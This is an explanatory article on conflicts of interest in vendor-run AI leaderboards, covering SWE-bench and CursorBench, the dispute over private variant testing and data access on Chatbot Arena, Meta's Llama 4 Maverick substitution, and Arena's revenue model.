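# Conflicts of interest in AI capability leaderboards run by vendors

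## What is a vendor-run leaderboard, and where does the conflict of interest lie?

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI systems by their scores on one or more benchmarks, or by users' votes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Machine-learning researchers have long used shared tests, such as the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs in computer vision, to see whose methods work best. Companies now also use the scores to sell their products. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and found that benchmarks are deeply embedded in corporate marketing. They also report that many of the tests originated in industry.

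A vendor-run leaderboard is a leaderboard or benchmark built, funded or published by a company with a commercial stake in the result. The company may be a lab that trains models, a maker of coding agents (programs in which a model writes and edits software over many steps), or an inference provider, which runs models on its own hardware and sells access to them. Some companies make rankings their whole business. Governments run leaderboards too. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French state's leaderboard, which has ranked models since November 2025 by the votes of people who chat with them in French.

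### From task to rank

SWE-bench is a coding benchmark that AI labs often cite when they launch a model. Ganhotra (2026) explains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that each task comes from an open-source project on the code-hosting site GitHub, where someone reported a bug or asked for a change. The model has to produce a patch, an edit to the code that deals with the request. Whoever assembles the task set decides which projects and kinds of bug to include, and whether to publish the tasks. Public tasks can end up in a model's training data, which is known as contamination.

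Then someone picks the exact model version and its settings. The same model can score quite differently depending on how long it is allowed to reason. CursorBench, the in-house benchmark of the coding-agent company Cursor, therefore lists most models separately at each effort level from Low to Max, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results.

The harness, or scaffold, is the software that connects the model to the task. It supplies prompts and tools, allows or forbids retries, limits time and tokens (the chunks of text in which providers meter usage), and feeds results back to the model. An agent's score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes the score as the product of model, scaffold and token budget.

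The scorer comes next. SWE-bench uses the open-source project's own test suite, which runs against the patch. This is about as mechanical as grading gets, but it still depends on human choices. For example, a test that expects a particular function name will fail a correct patch that uses a different one. Other benchmarks use a second language model or people as judges.

Aggregation combines many individual results into one score. For SWE-bench, the score is the percentage of tasks the model passes. Leaderboards based on votes need a more complex method, because each voter sees only two answers and picks the better one. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a strength and assumes that a system of strength a beats a system of strength b with probability a / (a + b). A system of strength 3 should therefore win three votes in four against a system of strength 1.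 The operator's software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes, and the operator decides which votes to include.

Ranking systems by score adds an error of its own. Every score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks, so the system in first place is probably there partly through luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrected for this on 14 benchmarks. The correction to the leader's score exceeded one percentage point on seven of them, and on 12 the top tier contained several models whose order could not be determined from the data. When the leaders are that close, a slightly favourable choice at any earlier step could decide which comes first.

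Finally, the vendor chooses which results to publish, when to publish them, and whose results to show alongside them. In an example from Ganhotra, OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for the company's previous model. The announcement included no rival's score and did not describe what the benchmark contained.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups these steps into three: choosing the benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The finer division is more useful for identifying conflicts of interest, because different parties can control different steps.

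| Step | SWE-bench score in a lab's launch post | CursorBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | The benchmark's builders | Cursor, from its users' sessions |
| Model version and settings | The lab | Cursor, from the versions on offer |
| Harness | The lab | Cursor |
| Scorer | The open-source project's tests, which the builders selected | Cursor |
| Aggregation | The builders | Cursor |
| Publication | The lab | Cursor |

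Outsiders can rarely retrace every step behind a benchmark result. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, only four of which came with scripts for replicating the results.

### Why vendors build benchmarks

A company that sells an AI product needs to measure how well it works, and public tests may not be adequate. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Cursor's evaluation team built CursorBench after noticing that public scores no longer matched how developers received new models. One task is a pasted error trace and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model challenges the user or goes along. Cursor has such material because programmers type it into Cursor all day, and a university group would struggle to collect anything like it.

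Money is another reason vendors run leaderboards. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs agents through standard harnesses, spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks once each, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Comparing six models on PaperBench, where agents must replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, costs more than $150,000 with three runs per model. The people who could do this work have also moved to industry, which about 70% of new AI PhDs joined in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

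Some useful tests are inexpensive, though. In *IBIB* (2026), employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, ranked eleven commercial systems for a measured inference cost of $245.99, excluding salaries. The company mainly supplied a reason to do the work, since the employees had built the benchmark as an internal check before releasing their own software.

### Conflict, bias and misconduct

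The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* adopts the US Institute of Medicine's definition, which is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For a leaderboard, the primary interest is giving readers an accurate comparison, and the secondary interest is usually revenue.

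According to the same article, an interest creates a conflict only if other people are relying on the judgement. While Iterate.ai used its test in-house, to decide whether its software was ready, it had every reason to want a true answer, and nobody outside the company relied on the results. The conflict began when the company published a ranking that included competitors' products, because readers then relied on the ranking. Iterate.ai disclosed the conflict and left its own systems out of the table. The conflict remains, however, because the company still stands to gain if buyers think less of its competitors, some of whose systems scored below 50.

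A conflict of interest can exist without anyone acting on it. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* describes it as only the potential or tendency for biased behaviour. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, which draws lessons from the tobacco industry, distinguishes individual conflicts from institutional ones. A company whose revenue depends on its leaderboard scores has an institutional conflict even if the engineer who keeps them is scrupulous.

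A leaderboard's results are biased if its method systematically favours some systems over others. An outsider with enough access can test for this by rerunning the comparison with different choices of method. Bias can arise without any commercial stake. The French government sells no models, yet *compar:IA* warns that the prompts people write and the kinds of people who vote influence the government's ranking.

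Misconduct means knowingly misleading the reader. It is the hardest of the three to establish, and much harm occurs without it. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that benchmarking damages smaller labs and marginalised users through ordinary practices that are each defensible on their own. They concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove.

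### Four kinds of stake

Vendors' stakes in leaderboards come in four main kinds.

- The operator ranks its own product. Cursor headlined the launch of its Composer 2.5 model in May 2026 with scores on CursorBench, as Ganhotra notes.
- The operator sells services to the companies it ranks. LMArena, the company behind the crowd-voted Chatbot Arena, began selling AI labs analytics on their models' performance in September 2025, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*.
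- A ranked company funds the operator or owns part of it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, and had access to most of its problems and solutions, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts.
- The operator sells training data or tools to the companies it ranks. Scale AI, whose business is paid data labelling, is a co-author of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that labs use to compare models.

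One company can hold several of these at once, and its position can change suddenly. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, Verdict reported. SpaceX's AI division, xAI, is trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, according to The Decoder, so Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, now ranks its owner's rivals. Anthropic had called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major lab's models alongside its own. That comment appeared in an undated article promoting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had just set CursorBench's top score, 72.9%. A rival's model in first place is evidence against the crudest suspicion, that Cursor puts itself on top. It is weaker evidence against subtler effects, since Cursor also offers that model to its customers.

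OpenAI's funding of Epoch AI and its access to the answers created a serious conflict of interest and gave it an opportunity that its competitors lacked. The contract alone does not establish whether OpenAI's score was too high. Branford and Kraft go beyond this evidence when they write that the arrangement "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

### What a rank is worth

Ganhotra argues that buyers act on the rankings, and cites a survey of 100 chief information officers (CIOs) in which external benchmark scores had become a routine input to choosing a model. His description fits *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) published for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They report that companies increasingly use external benchmarks "like LM Arena" as a first filter, much as they use the market charts of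 the research firm Gartner when they buy other software. Buyers told the firm that they still run their own trials, and one executive remarked that most models now do most tasks well enough, which makes price more important.

This evidence has its own conflict of interest. Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025) reported on 21 May 2025, less than three weeks before the survey appeared, that Andreessen Horowitz had co-led a $100 million investment in LMArena. An investor in a leaderboard gains when buyers believe that other buyers consult it. The finding may well be right, and busy executives plausibly want a shortlist, but it needs support from a source with no financial stake in LMArena.

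The best independent evidence on leaderboard users comes from a small study with mixed findings. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Seven knew that companies can game fixed benchmarks. All eight reportedly distrusted the rankings but still used them to narrow their search roughly. However, five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so they cannot have used them much. Seven chose models mainly on the recommendation of peers, who may be passing on what they saw on a leaderboard. The pressure to use rankings was clearest in natural-language processing, where all three interviewees said that reviewers expect comparisons with the top-ranked systems. The researchers note that eight people cannot represent a whole profession.

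Sales data show how much revenue depends on having a leading model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other firms took about four fifths of what it lost. A model therefore earns its largest share of revenue in the first few weeks, when its launch-day scores are fresh. The study does not isolate the effect of a published rank. A better model would win customers even without a leaderboard, and OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most.

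The labs' spending is perhaps the clearest sign of how much they value a high score. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to score well on one benchmark, the reasoning test ARC-AGI.

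## Did private testing and selective disclosure distort Chatbot Arena?

Chatbot Arena lets AI companies test unreleased models on its voters before deciding which one to release. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few large companies had used this arrangement to inflate their scores. The leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, rejected most of the argument. Both sides published enough of their arithmetic for an outsider to check it, and their numbers on the role of luck are close. They disagree mainly about whether a company that picks the variant voters like best has gamed the leaderboard or used it properly.

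### How votes become a score

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the voting works. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting before picking a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The operator chooses which two models to pair, and it changes each model's chance of appearing as models are added or removed.

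Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model and shows each model's strength on a logarithmic scale. If model A has the score R_A and model B has the score R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The expected share of votes depends only on the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 100 points, the higher-scoring model should win 64% of the votes, and with a gap of 20 points, 53%. A small lead can therefore decide which model ranks higher and still be hard to notice in use. People often call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess rating system. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that Elo gives recent results more weight, whereas Arena's current method counts every vote equally and assumes that the models do not change.

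Arena gives each model a single score, which predicts the results of some pairings better than others. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. They suggest that voters compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. Arena scores are thus a poor guide to how often a lab's new version will beat its old one.

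Style also affects the scores. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Since May 2025, Arena's default ranking has therefore used style control, which estimates how much these features sway votes and removes that effect from the scores. The private tests that Singh and colleagues documented took place a few months before this change.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

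Best-of-N selection means testing N variants of a model and publishing only the highest scorer. Even if all the variants are equally good, their scores will differ, because each depends on a limited number of votes from whoever visited. If F(x) is the probability that one variant scores below x, the probability that all N variants score below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) whenever N is at least two and the outcome is uncertain. The highest score is therefore more likely than a single score to reach x, so its expected value is higher.

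The excess depends on the number of variants and the measurement error, which is the standard deviation of a score around its true value. If errors are normally distributed, the excess grows quickly with the first few variants and more slowly as more are added.

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess if the measurement error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
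| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

A company that tests 27 equally good variants, each with a measurement error of 10 points, can expect the top scorer to look about 20 points better than it is. A 10-point error is realistic. By Singh and colleagues' formula for evenly matched models, the error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so reducing it to 10 points takes about 1,200 votes.

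New votes correct this excess because they don't depend on the variant's earlier luck. If the operator pools old and new votes, the excess halves to about 10 points after another 1,200 votes and falls to 2 points once the total reaches 12,000. If the operator discards the old votes, the expected excess disappears immediately.

Real variants differ in quality, though. If the true scores of 50 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant received 3,000 votes, the measurement error would be about 6 points, and the top scorer would appear about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points would remain however many new votes were collected, and only about four would be due to luck.

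Whether private testing and selective disclosure distort the score depends on what the reader thinks it measures. Arena's team argue in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on Singh and colleagues' paper, that helping to select the best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a fair answer if the score is meant to show which released model Arena's voters prefer, but it is less satisfactory if the score is taken as a sign of general ability, because the winning variant may simply have the answer length and bullet points that voters like. A competitor that submits a single model also cannot choose among variants. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a family of models with a lower average score overtook a better family because its maker could test several variants and the other company only one.

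### Who tested in private

The critics also had a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to check their numbers. Several of them, including all three corresponding authors, worked for Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and competes on Arena's leaderboard. Its newest model, Command A, ranked 19th at the time, according to the news site The Logic, and Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst had already said that the test did not show whether a model suited business customers. The Allen Institute for AI, where another author worked, also had models on the leaderboard. The critics disclose Cohere's submissions and write that the study began when Arena seemed to be showing Cohere's Aya Expanse model to voters too rarely.

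The researchers combined several datasets covering about two million battles, Arena's term for paired comparisons, and 243 models from 42 providers. Arena had removed the private tests from the data it released, so they searched for those tests themselves. From January to March 2025 they ran a script that visited the site, collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who they were. When a model repeatedly named a company, they attributed it to that company. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten, Amazon had seven and the startup Reka had one. They found none from academic labs.

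These counts are estimates, since models can be wrong about their own origins. Arena's experimental systems, which pass prompts on to other models, identified themselves as ChatGPT. Two of Meta's 27 variants identified themselves only once each. The script also missed some models. Fourteen never identified their maker, and the script found six pre-release models from Cohere, while Arena's records list nine over a slightly longer period. Arena did not dispute the Meta figure in its reply.

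Singh and colleagues describe the arrangement as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few preferred companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any company could submit as many variants as it liked if Arena had the capacity. In a statement quoted in Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, it added that one company's decision to run more tests did not mean another was treated unfairly. It also noted that Cohere had run nine tests, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The Cohere comparison proves little, because the researchers had submitted private variants for the study itself and say that Cohere had never tested privately before.

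Arena was right that the testing of unreleased models was no secret. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every company may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. The mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes the promised statement. Before then, the rule may have been the same for everyone, but a small lab could easily have been unaware of it, and few labs could afford to build 27 variants anyway.

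The paper goes further and accuses the largest labs of "apparent willful participation" in gaming the scores. Its evidence on intent is thin. The paper itself notes that developers commonly finish a project with several candidate models, each better at different things, and have to choose one. A lab that uses Arena's voters to help it choose may be doing honest product research while also inflating its score.

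### How large was the gain?

The most widely repeated claim in the dispute is that testing ten variants raises a score by about 100 points. It comes from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues drew the variants' true scores from a normal distribution around 1200 and recorded the highest. Arena correctly objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends entirely on the variance the researchers chose. Singh and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent, since an appendix gives the same simulation's gain as 50 points from 20 variants. The first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only about 27. The paper contains no measurement of the true spread among Meta's variants.

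Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real leaderboard data and assuming that all the variants were identical, and reported a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case, but their approximation overstates the expected maximum at this number of variants. The exact multiplier in the table above gives about 14 points, so the two sides are only about three points apart on the effect of luck. Both accept that this effect shrinks as votes accumulate. Arena's simulation cannot measure any gain from real differences between variants, because it assumes there are none.

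The researchers also ran two experiments on the live leaderboard in March 2025. In one, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same model. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had an error bar of roughly plus or minus 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Arena made this objection and added that there was no evidence the two copies would have received different ranks, which take the error bars into account. The result shows that chance can place a model above four others in a list sorted by score, but not that the advantage would last.

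For the other experiment, they submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered strong candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The error bars, which reach as far as 29 points on the higher score and 23 on the lower, overlap slightly, but overlap is a crude test. If these are the usual 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 3% of comparisons. This is moderate evidence that the versions differed in their appeal to voters. However, it comes from one pair, and the researchers say that they show the extreme ends of the scores, so their reporting involves some selection.

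The experiment also allows a rough check on the simulations. Two candidates would typically score about 30 points apart if the spread were 27 points, and about 73 apart if it were 65. The actual gap of 38 points fits the smaller spread better, so the claimed gain of 100 points from testing ten variants is probably too high, at least for models like Cohere's.

Cohere's team stood by its argument. The revised version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, from May 2025, includes the error bars that Arena had complained were missing and a separate calculation for identical variants, which the team calls the less realistic case. In slides for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, the team still presented both live experiments as evidence that the ability to retract scores skews them upwards. The paper's conference abstract no longer names Meta, but refers to one provider that tested 27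 private variants before making public one model, which ranked second.

Arena left part of the criticism unanswered. It said it had designed its policy to stop companies from reporting their highest score from testing, because it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that a company can get the same result by releasing whichever variant scored highest and leaving the other scores unpublished. He wanted each top model to carry a footnote giving the number of variants its maker had tested and all of their scores. Readers could then tell whether voters liked all the variants or only one outlier. Researchers could also run the simulations with a measured spread of scores instead of an assumed one.

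*Leaderboard Hacking* argues that even leaderboards designed impartially and in good faith can be manipulated as long as they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, and points to research on companies that benefit from submitting copies of a model. Arena's commercial ties to the labs did not create these weaknesses, but they could reduce its motive to fix them.

### Votes and prompts as training data

A company whose model competes in Arena can learn what users ask, as well as how its model scores. Companies that serve their models through their own interfaces receive every prompt sent to those models. Companies that relied on a third party for hosting had to request data from Arena, which would share up to 20% of the relevant conversations.

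Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download under certain conditions, received 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open-source licences received 8.8%. Arena objected that the 8.8% figure left out well-known open models such as Meta's Llama, and put the correct share for open models at 40.9%. The revised paper lists both categories, which add up to 38.5%, so most of the gap between the two sides' figures comes from whether open-weight models are counted as open.

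The paper also compares how often Arena shows each company's models. On their busiest days, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in 34% of the battles that the script collected, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka. These peaks exaggerate the difference. The script usually caught between 100 and 200 battles a day, and the researchers took the highest daily figure for any of a company's models. Companies with more models therefore had more chances of an unusually high result, which is another case of best-of-N selection. OpenAI's peak was 34 of 100 battles on 28 February 2025, when its GPT-4.5 model was a day old. Even so, luck cannot explain a tenfold gap. Arena says openly that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. The largest labs tend to have several of those models, so this policy gives them more data, whatever Arena's intention.

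To find out whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Conversations from Arena made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the training was otherwise the same. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% at the 30% share and 49.9% at the 70% share. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

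The researchers report a 112% relative gain on ArenaHard and read the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had learned Arena's peculiarities. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the experiment is not evidence about the real leaderboard. That goes too far, because ArenaHard was built to predict Arena results and its rankings correlate closely with them. But a correlation across many existing models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters. The MMLU comparison is also weak evidence of overfitting, because practice at conversation might make a model more helpful to everyone without improving its score on a multiple-choice exam. Conversations from a different group of users would have been a better control. The NeurIPS abstract is more careful than the earlier one and specifies that the 112% gain was on ArenaHard.

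Repeated questions can give labs a more direct advantage. Of the prompts Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. A lab with a large sample of one month's questions has therefore already seen some of the questions used to test its models the following month.

The paper's remaining criticism is about retired models. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025. The proportion was modestly higher for open-weight models (87.8%) and open-source models (89%) than for proprietary ones (80%). A retired model keeps a score based on the questions people asked while it was active, and those questions change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired before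 the rise would not have benefited from it. In a simulation with four imaginary models, retiring one of them halfway through changed the final order. The researchers had given these models sharply different strengths on two tasks, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how much it changed Arena's real rankings. Arena accepted this part of the criticism and promised to mark retired models clearly.

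### Llama 4 Maverick

In the best-known case, which involves a different practice, Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but the version of Llama 4 Maverick that the public could download was not the one that had earned a high place on Chatbot Arena. The ranked version was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

Arena responded with a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog on 8 April. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its policy. The Decoder reported that the downloadable version performed significantly worse and that Meta acknowledged it had used a chatbot optimised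 for the benchmark.

More votes could not have corrected this error, because they would have made the experimental version's score more precise, and nobody could download that version. The case is also the closest thing to direct evidence that a lab can tune a model to Arena's voters, since voters rated two versions with the same name and maker very differently.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, returned to the subject in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he added that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Branford and Kraft treat the remark as an admission of manipulation. LeCun was a senior insider, but he was also leaving to start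 his own AI company and was openly critical of Meta's management. In the quoted remarks, he does not specify which benchmarks he meant. His account agrees with what Arena and Meta had already conceded about Chatbot Arena, but it needs more support as evidence about Llama 4's other published scores.

The substitution comes closest to misconduct of these practices. Meta put "Experimental" in the model's name, so it did not completely hide the difference. But a reader who saw a high rank for Llama 4 Maverick would naturally assume it belonged to the released version, and Meta was in a position to know that it did not.

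### What Arena has changed

Arena now has rules against some of these practices. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April 2026, Arena marks a score as preliminary if it collected the votes before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough new votes have come in. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but does not specify how many new votes are enough.

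The label is a sensible response to the risk of choosing a variant whose high score was partly luck. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes for a score, which implies a measurement error of about 11 points, so the top scorer among 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high. How quickly that excess fades depends on whether Arena discards the earlier votes or pools them with the new ones, which the policy leaves open.

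Another rule addresses the Maverick problem. If a company wants a score to appear at launch while its model is available only on Arena, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also make the model public within two weeks and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model. Arena requires the written confirmation only for these early releases.

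Since June 2025, Arena has also kept a public list of retired models. Its sampling rules now require at least one publicly available model in every battle and two in at least 20% of battles, so unreleased models may appear in up to 80%. Arena says it reweights votes so that uneven sampling does not bias the scores. Reweighting does not equalize access to users' prompts, however, because a company whose models appear more often still collects more of them.

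Arena appears to have retreated on open data. In its mid-2025 policy, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, starting on 1 July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. In the 2026 version, Arena says it releases "a fraction" of the data it collects.

Singh and colleagues urged Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of variants, but the rules on private testing have barely changed. Arena still lets companies test multiple variants, with no fixed limit beyond its own capacity, and a company can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. Arena shares the results privately with the company and removes the model from the site. If a model is already public, Arena will not stop a test once it has begun, and it publishes the score regardless of the result.

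## Can a leaderboard stay neutral when the companies it ranks pay for it?

Arena now makes its money by selling evaluations to AI companies, including the labs whose models it ranks. It also has to enforce its testing rules against those labs. Its founders say no company can buy a better place on the public leaderboard. They are probably right in the narrow sense that nobody can pay Arena to edit a score, but paying customers receive feedback and data that help them build models Arena's voters will like, which can raise those models' ranks.

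### How Arena makes money

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site before it became a business, was already testing unreleased models for commercial developers (LMSYS, 2024).

An investor at Andreessen Horowitz set up a legal entity for Arena and gave it grants before its researchers had committed to starting a business, according to *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, Latent Space's notes to a podcast interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. In April 2025 Arena's team wrote that they hadn't "fully worked out the business model", but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations to speed up development. That September they launched a paid service called AI Evaluations.

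| Date | New investment | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | None yet | $600 million |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $30 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | None announced | $100 million | |
| October 2026 | $200 million | Over $100 million | $3.1 billion |

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the University of California's investment arm was one of the two lead investors in January. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla led the October round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

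In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos announced in June that annualised revenue had reached $100 million. Annualised revenue projects a short period's income over a full year, so the figure corresponds to about $8.3 million a month, not a year's actual sales. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged that the income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring.

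In its launch announcement for AI Evaluations, LMArena offered in-depth evaluations based on its users' feedback, representative samples of that feedback, and contracts with guaranteed delivery dates. The buyers are AI labs, other businesses and software developers. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) describes diagnostic reports that cover separate domains such as mathematics and coding. The price depends on how many battles, votes and prompts a customer uses, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

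Visitors can read the public leaderboard, chat with the models and vote for free, and Arena does not pay them. Sacra compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences, because Arena collects ordinary users' preferences and sells the results to the labs. Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs to grade answers, charges labs $60 to $200 an hour for their work. By contrast, Angelopoulos told Latent Space that most of the $100 million Arena raised in May 2025 would go towards running the models for its free users.

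### The founders' case

Angelopoulos calls the public leaderboard a charity. He says that a company can't pay to add or remove a model, and that the scores reflect only users' votes. When LMArena launched the paid service, it promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest.

The voting system supports this claim. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the official ranking only if the voter cast it before seeing the models' names. An employee who wanted to help a customer would have to add, delete or reweight votes, and several people would probably notice. Arena has also published the code that turns votes into scores, and since July 2025 it has kept a public log of changes to the method.

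Arena exaggerates, though, when it says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard" with the data it has released. Outsiders can check that the code works as described, but because Arena releases only a fraction of the votes, they cannot confirm that it counted every vote or reproduce the published scores exactly. A random sample would at least show whether those scores were roughly right, but Arena currently chooses which votes to release.

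The rest of the founders' case is about self-interest. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that labs pay for the same voters and ranking method that the public sees, so suspected favouritism would make both less valuable. This is partly right, because a lab deciding which of five variants to release needs an honest answer and would waste its money on a flattering one. But the same lab wants a high public rank whether or not the model deserves it, and the fear of a scandal only discourages favouritism that outsiders could detect.

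Arena's reputation has already been attacked once, without visible harm to the business. Arena raised $100 million the month after Singh and colleagues published their criticism, and its annualised revenue reached $100 million 14 months after the paper appeared. Customers may have decided that Arena had the stronger case, or labs may be willing to pay for a leaderboard as long as their own customers read it. Either way, the claim that lost trust would destroy the business is plausible but still has little evidence behind it.

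### How paying can help without changing a vote

The most direct advantage of paying is better feedback. Suppose a lab has two variants of a model whose true scores differ by 10 points. With 1,000 votes each, the measurement error on each score is about 11 points, and the better variant scores higher about 74% of the time. With 10,000 votes each, the error falls to about 3.5 points, and the better variant scores higher about 98% of the time. Since Arena charges by volume, a lab with more money can choose its release more reliably. Its advantage also lasts, because voters actually prefer the variant it chose.

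Arena can treat every model the same way, as it promised, and still produce a ranking that favours its customers. Readers who use that ranking to compare the labs' general technical ability are partly comparing how much each lab spent on Arena.

Smaller labs aren't shut out, since LMArena offered flexible pricing to non-profit organisations and developers of open-weight models. But Arena's policy has no rule for dividing its limited testing capacity between paying customers and everyone else, and Arena has a reason to serve paying customers first because it has promised them results by a certain date. The number of tests is substantial. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* counts more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 models on the public leaderboard.

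A lab can also act on the feedback quickly. Arena lets a model's maker choose the system prompt (the hidden instructions that tell a model how to behave) for its public test. If a lab learned from a diagnostic report that voters disliked its model's curt answers to coding questions, it could try to fix that with a new system prompt, without retraining the model.

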